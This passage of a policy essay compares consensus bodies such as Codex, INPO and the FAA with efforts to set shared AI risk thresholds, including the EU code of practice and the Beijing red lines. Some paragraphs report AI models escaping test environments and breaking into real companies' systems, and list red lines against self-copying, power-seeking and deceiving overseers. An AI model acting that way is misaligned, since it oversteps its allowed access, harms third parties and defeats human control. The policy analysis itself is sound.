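Codex has found it harder to manage disagreement. The UN's food and health agencies set it up in 1963 to write food standards, including limits on pesticide and drug residues. The standards are voluntary, but since 1995 world trade rules have treated them as a benchmark. A country that bans food meeting a Codex standard may have to justify the ban scientifically or face trade penalties, so governments have a strong reason to fight over the standards.

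Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. A committee of scientists that advises Codex judged small residues in meat to be safe, and the United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set a limit. The European Union, China and Russia, which had banned the drug, opposed this. After years without consensus, Codex adopted the limit in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

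The dispute was partly about evidence. The European Food Safety Authority had complained that the main human study involved only six healthy men, too few to establish a safe dose. But opponents also cared about animal welfare and about consumers who didn't want the drug in their food at any dose. A larger study could have addressed the concern about the safe dose, but not these other objections.

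The vote set a limit but did not settle the dispute. The European Union kept its ban, and within months Russia restricted American meat over the same drug. A 1995 Codex vote had a similar result. It approved growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, but Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. When it later lost a trade case over the ban, it accepted penalties rather than lift it.

After a narrow vote on an AI threshold, governments on the losing side would probably keep their own rules too, and developers would still face different limits in different places. But waiting for consensus would have left Codex with no limit for ractopamine. ICAO adopts a standard and requires governments to declare any departures from it. This approach may suit AI better, because the majority would share a standard and everyone would know which governments had rejected it.

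### Negotiated rulemaking

A US agency usually drafts a rule by itself, asks the public for comments and then publishes the final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings together a committee of people who represent the affected interests. If they reach consensus, the agency normally proposes the rule they agreed on, and the public can still comment. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1990. Its supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits, because they thought people would rarely sue over a rule they had helped to write.

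In 1997 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims and found little support for either. Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about three years on average, roughly as long as comparable rules written the ordinary way. Opponents challenged six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with between a quarter and a third of its other significant rules, depending on which ones he counted.

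Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise the procedure, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had included rules that were never fully negotiated, counted delays after the committee had finished, and treated minor lawsuits like serious ones. By Harter's count, negotiation cut the time by about a third. Harter had a personal stake in the method, but he was right that a lawsuit over a detail matters less than a challenge to the whole rule. Coglianese answered that leaving out the failed negotiations makes the method look better than it is. An agency deciding whether to negotiate can't know beforehand which attempts will fail, so Coglianese's approach is more useful for that decision.

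In a study also published in 2000, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin compared the experiences of people involved in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Participants in negotiated rules were more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought better of the final rule. They also said that participating took more time and effort, which is a serious problem for small organisations. Langbein and Kerwin found no clear difference in lawsuits. The comparison may make negotiation look better than it is, because agencies choose which rules to negotiate and may pick those on which agreement is likely.

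Agreements can also fail if the government changes them later. In 1991 oil companies, ethanol producers, environmental groups and others agreed on the outline of rules for cleaner petrol. The government later added a requirement that favoured ethanol. The oil industry sued, and a court struck the requirement down in 1995. Developers would have little reason to make concessions on an AI threshold if they expected officials to change the terms afterwards.

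A committee can be useful even if it fails to agree. The FAA was the first to use the method, in 1983, to update its limits on pilots' working hours. The committee did not reach full consensus, but the FAA learned enough from it to write a rule that the parties largely accepted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long let some engineers at aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. The engineers know the aircraft better than government staff do, and the agency can't afford to hire enough people to check everything. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this arrangement, including the FAA's close work with Boeing, as an example of how industry and government can share experts.

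Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who assessed the design did not fully understand the change. After two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded later in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly.

The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA and from pilots. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did approval work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers had the expertise to find the problem, but Boeing wanted the aircraft approved and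 decided their pay and promotion.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. Although this risk was unacceptable, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, because no rule required grounding it and the FAA trusted the new instructions for pilots as a temporary measure. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

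In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do this work and barred the manufacturer from interfering with them. AI developers that pay for evaluators inside their own offices will face the same problem, so the evaluators' terms of employment may matter as much as their technical skill.

### What the more successful bodies share

INPO and CAST have the strongest reputations among these bodies, and neither had to decide how much risk is acceptable. The NRC and the FAA had already set the basic requirements, so members could concentrate on making plants and aircraft safer than the law required. Codex and the EPA's committees had to agree on limits, which led to narrow votes and lawsuits. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that an AI consensus body would find it easier to agree on tests and good practice than on a risk limit.

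Researchers and official inquiries have suggested several conditions for consensus bodies to succeed. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. Such evidence can show how a body worked but can rarely separate the effects of different causes.

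Companies have more reason to police each other if one company's accident hurts them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees made this argument about INPO in his 1990s book *Hostages of Each Other*. But a shared reputation isn't enough. The chemical industry also feared for its reputation after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and it launched a safety programme called Responsible Care. A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

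Responsible Care had no outside checks in the years these studies mostly cover, and its industry association rarely if ever used its power to expel a member. So a company could join for the publicity and change very little. The need for a penalty has the best evidence of all the conditions, because these researchers could compare members with non-members. But they measured pollution, which may not tell us much about rare catastrophes.

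A strong regulator seems to help too. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary programme, run by the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's head called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. The oil spill commission also found that offshore oil workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. Weather, types of work and reporting may also differ, but the gap is large.

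The other conditions rest on case studies alone:

- **Inspectors who know the industry but don't judge their own employer.** INPO never uses visiting inspectors from the company under inspection, and it pays its permanent staff industry salaries. Boeing's engineers assessed their own employer's aircraft.
- **Protection for people who share bad news.** INPO and ASIAS both remove names before they share lessons. Nobody has measured how much less companies would report if their names became public.
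- **A separate organisation for lobbying.** The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while also lobbying against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that its standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

The last problem is a particular danger when everyone has to agree, because one company can block a strict threshold and the others may settle for one it already meets. CAST partly avoided this by ranking hazards with accident data, which made it harder for a member to argue that its own problem was unimportant.

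### Proposals for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, proposed an equivalent of INPO for AI in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows it well and has a reason to think highly of it. He distinguishes learning about new risks, which INPO does, from imposing binding rules and penalties, which governments do. Under his proposal, experts from AI companies would inspect one another's work, starting with a few large companies in the United States. Victor told KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that INPO also began as an informal, non-binding arrangement.

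Victor expects several difficulties. AI companies may refuse to lend their best people or expose their secrets to competitors, so he would hire engineers who care about safety and pay them well. Companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher government regulation, but he thinks the US government can no longer make that threat credible. He also doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to push companies to regulate themselves. A company that refused to join could undermine the arrangement.

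In October 2026, Bhardwaj made a similar proposal in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He argues that AI companies are hostages of one another because a reckless release by one pressures the others to follow. A careless nuclear operator endangered the other operators' reputations but gave them no reason to become careless themselves, whereas an AI company that takes fewer precautions may win customers, at least until something goes wrong.

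Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so a company wouldn't lose business by teaching another how to run a plant. AI developers sell competing products to the same customers, and sharing a useful safety technique may reveal how a model works. INPO's timetable would need to change as well, since a developer could release several models in the two years between inspections.

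*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Competitors distrust each other, and cooperation may break competition law. The paper suggests that the government could require AI developers to buy insurance, preferably from an insurer they own jointly. The insurer would inspect the developers, as INPO inspects nuclear plants for NEIL, and the government could protect the arrangement from competition law.

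The timing of payments might affect how soon companies start to care about each other's safety. A 1975 law made American nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, but they owed nothing until one happened, and they set up INPO and their joint insurer only after Three Mile Island. The paper therefore argues for premiums paid in advance instead, which give companies a financial reason to care about each other's safety before a disaster. But insurers have little accident data on AI, so they would struggle to set premiums that reflect the risk.

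In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. This model is stricter than INPO, which relies mostly on pressure, because FINRA can fine and expel firms. Leading AI companies would fund the new body, Fortune (2026) reports. According to Bloomberg, the Trump administration was also considering such a body, under a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

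An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that voluntary action is inadequate for AI because some of the harm could be irreversible, and calls for checks before dangerous capabilities reach the public. The new body would need a supervisor, and another Lawfare analysis finds drawbacks with every candidate. The SEC has the most experience with such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to assess cyber or biological threats. A new agency would avoid this problem but could take years to create.

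The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to the power such a body would have. A stockbroker that FINRA expels may have to leave the business, and so could an expelled AI company. Large companies could then use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Cato also argues that the government has gradually taken control of FINRA's rules and decisions, so a private AI body might not stay independent for long. The objection about power applies less to an INPO-style body, which would not need legal power to exclude anyone, but such a body would also have less influence over a company that refuses to cooperate.

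Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, rates it the weakest of four approaches because nobody independent can certify that companies keep their promises. The rating excludes arrangements with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, which the paper says could do better. It therefore applies more to today's company policies than to a well-designed INPO for AI. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), about a new voluntary AI accord, argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. INPO's history supports this argument, since INPO has always worked alongside the NRC.

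*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers apply nuclear precedents to AI, finds that work on domestic safety regulation is quite optimistic about adapting existing frameworks. Some of that optimism seems justified for INPO. An AI version could send experienced people to check how developers run tests, protect models from theft and respond to incidents, and it could share what they learn without naming the developers.

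The INPO model would be much less suitable for choosing the thresholds themselves. INPO's board consists mainly of senior industry executives, its grades are secret and the public has no vote. Nuclear operators could accept secret grades partly because the NRC published its own rules and inspection findings. If an AI body set thresholds in the same way, the people exposed to the risk would have no say in the limit and could not check whether a developer had exceeded it.

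## Attempts to agree on thresholds for AI

No AI body yet resembles INPO or Codex, but several large groups have tried to agree on which AI risks are unacceptable. They include about a thousand participants in an EU drafting process, scientists from China and the West, and the legislatures of California and New York. Most named similar dangers, but few could agree on what level of risk is unacceptable.

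### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly large-scale harms that they could cause. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice, which developers can sign as a recognised way to comply.

According to the European Commission, the work began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, after a consultation had brought in almost 430 submissions. The participants split into four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

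The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote each draft, read the comments and decided what to change, without a vote by the participants. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Lexis+, a legal news service, gave 2 May 2025 as the date for the final version, but the chairs finished it in July. Nine of the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Two of the nine, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote research on risk thresholds for AI.

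Developers had more access to the drafters than other participants did. They attended separate workshops, which the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists alongside the working groups. In the much larger working-group meetings, the Commission invited only a "balanced set" of participants to speak, according to its *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, complained that this gave AI companies privileged influence over rules for themselves.

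Separate workshops are defensible because only developers know what some of the measures would involve in practice. But civil society groups had reason to worry about the results. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The timing doesn't prove the workshops caused this change.

### What the code requires on acceptable risk

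The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but allows it to do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". The developer then sorts its models into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, so a developer can comply without stating a probability of harm as a number.

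The developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and attackers who get around the safeguards, but the code sets no minimum size. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached.

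Suppose two companies have models that each complete a simulated cyberattack in 20% of attempts. The first company has set its limit at 10%, so it has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second has set its limit at 50% and can release its model unchanged. Both could comply with the code if the AI Office accepts their reasons for choosing those limits. METR has written sample wording for unacceptable tiers, and companies that copy it may end up with similar limits, but the code doesn't require them to use it.

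CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the rule that companies set their criteria in advance an important safeguard, because it stops them from adjusting the criteria to suit a particular release. The rule is better than having no criteria, but the safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a company may finalise its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It can also revise the framework later, as long as it records what changed and why.

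### Who signed the code, and how it applies

About two dozen companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in its own way. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

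The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them for older ones from August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It can demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the rules.

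A lot therefore depends on whether officials are willing and able to reject a company's reasons. The chairs had doubts about whether officials would be able to. In a statement published with the code, they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit abroad, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. They had also written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

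In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A few months of enforcement is too little to test that claim. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge, because companies send their full frameworks and reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to manage the risk.

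### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small private meetings of senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. Participants include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Each meeting ends with a statement that those present are willing to sign. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, signed three of these statements, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

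At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the group recommended compulsory registration of models above "a certain capability threshold", as reported in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They didn't say what the threshold should be. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on five red lines. In shortened form, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
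- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could do any of these things.

These lines are much more specific than a general call for safety, and scientists from rival countries signed them. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" each leave a threshold undefined. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two signatories of the Beijing statement could reasonably disagree about whether those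 models had crossed the fourth line, because nobody has defined how large a loss must be to count as serious.

The group partly addressed this problem in Venice in September 2024. Its recommendations, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, included "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. For example, if the red line is a model copying itself to an outside server, a model might reach the early-warning threshold when it completes half of the steps in a sealed test. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the threshold. For models above it, they would have to submit a safety case, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release.

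This procedure would be workable, but someone still has to choose the capability levels. The scientists called for more research to build consensus on the red lines. A later statement, summarised in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, calls for red lines that outsiders can verify and an international body to coordinate the standards. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the group warned that AI is reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology. None of these statements contains a test score or a probability that a regulator could use as a limit.

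### Open letters

More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not.

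The signatories left governments to decide what the red lines should be, but gave examples, such as banning the use of AI for launching nuclear weapons or for mass surveillance. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes the route they suggested, in which countries would draft red lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, international forums would endorse the results, and a binding treaty would follow. The campaign argued on its website, as quoted by CoinGeek, that red lines were feasible because companies' own safety frameworks already put some into practice. Transformer expected American opposition to prevent much concrete action. Governments had not agreed on any such set of red lines by late November 2026.

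A month after the Global Call, more than 1,000 people signed a statement that proposed an unusual kind of threshold. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports. This sensibly leaves the technical question to scientists and gives the public a say, but the signatories didn't explain how to measure either condition. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and 30% thought it could kill everyone, people would disagree about whether that was a broad consensus.

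In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* in response to a series of escapes by AI models from test environments. In one case, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real companies because a partner's test environment had accidentally stayed connected to the internet. The letter had 499 signatures within a week, according to InfoCom.

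The scientists recommended that organisations initially keep "cyber-capable" models disconnected from the internet. They also recommended that governments and experts set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the reports public.

The letter is a good example of cooperation between fields, since computer security specialists such as Dan Boneh and Lorrie Cranor signed it alongside AI researchers such as Bengio. The signatories also agreed on a concrete safeguard, which most of the earlier statements lack, but they didn't define "cyber-capable model". The term could cover any model that can find a simple flaw in a program, which may include most models now on sale, or only the very few that can break into a well-defended network. The proposed body would probably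 have to choose a threshold before it could standardise anything else.

The letter gives nobody legal power over developers, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed it, compared the proposed body to the investigation of air accidents, which helps the whole industry learn. He also said that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same regulations. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and don't show that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Reuters. The letter's main recommendation, disconnecting a test environment, would help on either view.

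### The International AI Safety Report

Governments began the International AI Safety Report after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to establish what scientists know about the risks. Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026.

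The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence and describes where its experts disagree, but doesn't recommend policies. The first edition reported, for example, that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A vote or an average would have hidden this disagreement.

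The first edition also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous capability may appear before they are ready. One way to address this is to attach a safeguard to a threshold, so that a government decides now what has to happen if the evidence appears. But the experts left governments to choose the thresholds.

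This keeps the science separate from the decision, as the US National Research Council recommended in 1983. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, also has instructions not to prescribe policy. This separation makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept the same evidence. However, no international body is responsible for turning that evidence into a limit.

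### Chinese frameworks

Chinese organisations have produced their own frameworks, which vary in detail. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. It distinguishes between risks within AI systems, risks from their use, and wider effects on society, and it has a separate part on AI agents. Chinese companies have also signed a joint safety commitment organised by an industry alliance.

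Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, have taken the most precise approach. The first version of their framework, from July 2025, used yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. The lines divide models into three zones, much like the three bands in British nuclear regulation. The laboratory then tested leading models and reported that none had crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

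This shows that researchers can turn red lines into tests and apply them to models from several companies. But one laboratory and its partner chose the lines, so their framework is closer to a company's policy than to a consensus. The results also describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The two organisations published a second version in July 2026.

A much broader group contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report lists more than 50 contributing organisations, including the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, several cybersecurity companies, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. No American developer is listed. The contents are the writing group's own assessments and don't represent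 the position of any contributor or country.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort risks by how urgent they are and how severe the consequences could be. For urgent risks with widespread, irreversible consequences, they recommend testing before release, "capability thresholds set in advance" and ways for people to take over or shut the system down. They don't say where to set the thresholds. Their rankings of urgency and severity are qualitative, and they deliberately avoid defining frontier AI by a fixed amount of computation.

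The report also compares how well 24 countries are prepared, using public information up to August 2026. These four results are particularly relevant to shared thresholds:

| What a country needs | Countries with fairly stable arrangements, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |
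| Exchanging warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |

Governments therefore seem better prepared to write a threshold than to apply one. The scores measure what countries have made public, and the writers warn against using them as a ranking, but the gap between the first row and the others is large.

### Harm figures in American law

Laws in California and New York are the main exceptions to the lack of numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures.

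Legislators seem to have reached these figures by bargaining. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, a rule that would have worked more like a threshold than the definition of catastrophe does. New York dropped the ban when it brought the law into line with California's, which gave the two states a common definition.

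The figures set a severity but no maximum probability, and a risk threshold needs both. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The harm is large enough to count in both cases. The law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which may exclude the second model, but it doesn't specify how likely an incident must be for the risk to be material.

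Still, the figures give specialists a common starting point. An expert panel can estimate the probability of an incident that kills more than 50 people much more easily than the probability of a "severe" one. If a legislature later added a maximum yearly probability, it would have a complete risk threshold.

The original 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies set standards and certify developers that met them. The state's attorney general would have approved these "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. California has since enacted SB 813 in a different form.

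Under the original plan, experts could have updated the standards faster than legislators can change a law. The plan also gave developers a reason to take part, which voluntary bodies often struggle to do. But a developer could have chosen among several certifiers, so each certifier would have had a reason to attract customers with easier standards. The attorney general would have needed enough expertise to notice this and withdraw approval.

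### Agreement on dangers, and little on numbers

These groups worked in different ways and under different political systems, but their lists of dangers overlap a lot:

| Attempt | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each developer decides |
| Beijing red lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
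| October 2026 letter | No | Yes | Partly | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to governments |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The overlap is less impressive than it looks because many of the same people took part. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, helped write the EU code, joined the International Dialogues and signed both the Global Call and the October letter. Zeng Yi, who co-led the November report, had signed three of the Dialogues' statements. If these people share a blind spot, it could appear in every document, so the Paris participants' warning about groupthink applies here too.

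The groups also rank the dangers differently. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider crime, false information and failures in important systems the most pressing dangers for now, and think the conditions that would lead to a catastrophe are still poorly understood. The EU code adds harmful manipulation to the three dangers in the table. A government worried mainly about fraud may not want to use its limited expertise to set a threshold for loss of control.

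Experts find it easier to agree on safety measures than on thresholds. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists in AI and in areas such as critical infrastructure. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would reduce systemic risk. 98% considered such audits feasible, but auditors can only check a model against a threshold that someone has set.

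### Did vagueness make agreement possible?

A sceptic could say that these groups agreed only because they avoided setting precise limits. A Chinese scientist and an American one can both oppose AI that increases its power "unduly", since each can decide what the word means. The first firm number might divide them, as the limit for ractopamine divided Codex. On this view, vague wording only postpones disagreement, and companies can claim to follow it whatever they do.

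This objection is partly right. The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company decide which risks are intolerable, which probably helped sixteen very different companies to sign. But some thresholds are vague because evidence is lacking. Anterola and colleagues didn't have to satisfy any negotiating partners when they tried to set a threshold for biological attacks, and they still found too little evidence for a number. More research could help in such cases, but it would help much less where people know what they would have to give up under a precise limit and don't want to.

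*AI risk thresholds*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends that governments start with imperfect thresholds. They would begin with qualitative ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself or help make a biological agent, combined with a limit on training computation. Experts would then replace these with measurable limits where they can. The paper's main argument is that AI is developing so quickly that waiting for certainty would mean having no common standard in the meantime. It cites radiology and food safety as fields that relied on expert consensus when data were scarce.

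The history of radiology supports this. In 1928 an international committee issued its first advice on protecting people who worked with X-rays and radium. It covered working hours and shielding but set no dose limit. The committee added one in 1934, based on rather crude evidence about visible injuries. Its successors have repeatedly tightened the limit for workers, which is now more than twenty times stricter. But nobody can measure dangerous capability in AI as well as the committee could measure radiation doses in 1934.

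Environmental treaties that began with vague commitments have had very different results. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, without committing to specific cuts. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, and they later strengthened that commitment. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they didn't adopt a limit of 2°C of warming until 2010, and emissions kept rising.

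Few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and substitutes could be developed, whereas almost every business contributed to climate change and cutting emissions was expensive. AI resembles the ozone case in that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate and check. But as with climate change, limits could be expensive, because those companies expect enormous profits from more capable models. Governments also see such models as a source of national power.

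A vague text is more likely to become precise if someone has a duty to revise it by a certain date. The Global Call sets a date but gives no particular body the job, while the October letter proposes a body without a deadline. A commissioner of the Global Council for Responsible AI, which runs a separate red-lines project, argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* that red lines have to become requirements that outsiders can test. The council's project has not yet reached that stage.

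The EU code comes closest. Signatories generally have to review their frameworks every year, and the chairs want the whole safety chapter reviewed regularly, for instance every two years. The AI Office will also have a set of frameworks from competing developers, including their tiers and reasons, which no other regulator has. It could compare the companies' limits and require the most permissive companies to justify the difference. Confidentiality rules restrict what it can publish, but it could report the range of limits without naming the companies, which would give specialists and the public actual limits to debate.

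## What stands in the way of shared AI thresholds

If the AI Office published the range of limits that developers use, everyone could see which companies are most permissive. Those companies might still refuse to tighten their limits, because a cautious company can lose customers to a careless one. Agreement is also harder because companies help write the rules they will have to follow, and outsiders can't check their tests. Many countries and charities can't afford to take part, and the United States and China distrust each other.

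### Competition

Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the market. Each can adopt a strict threshold, which delays some of its models, or a loose one. The table gives invented figures for each company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the losses it expects from AI accidents.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 7, B 7 | A −1, B 10 |
| A is loose | A 10, B −1 | A 4, B 4 |

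Both companies do better if both are strict (7 each) than if both are loose (4 each). But A earns more by being loose whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 7 if B is strict, and 4 instead of −1 if B is loose. The same is true for B, so both end up loose.

A promise to be strict doesn't solve the problem, because either company could gain $3 billion by breaking it. A fine might solve it. If a loose company has to pay $4 billion, A does better by staying strict if it expects B to do the same. If the fine is above $5 billion, A does better by staying strict even if B cheats. The regulator also has to catch cheats often enough. If it catches only one in four, a $4 billion fine costs a cheat $1 billion on average, which is less than the $3 billion it could gain by cheating.

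Companies can gain from caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but Anthropic and OpenAI have recently delayed work on new models when no law required it.

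OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, Anews reports. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

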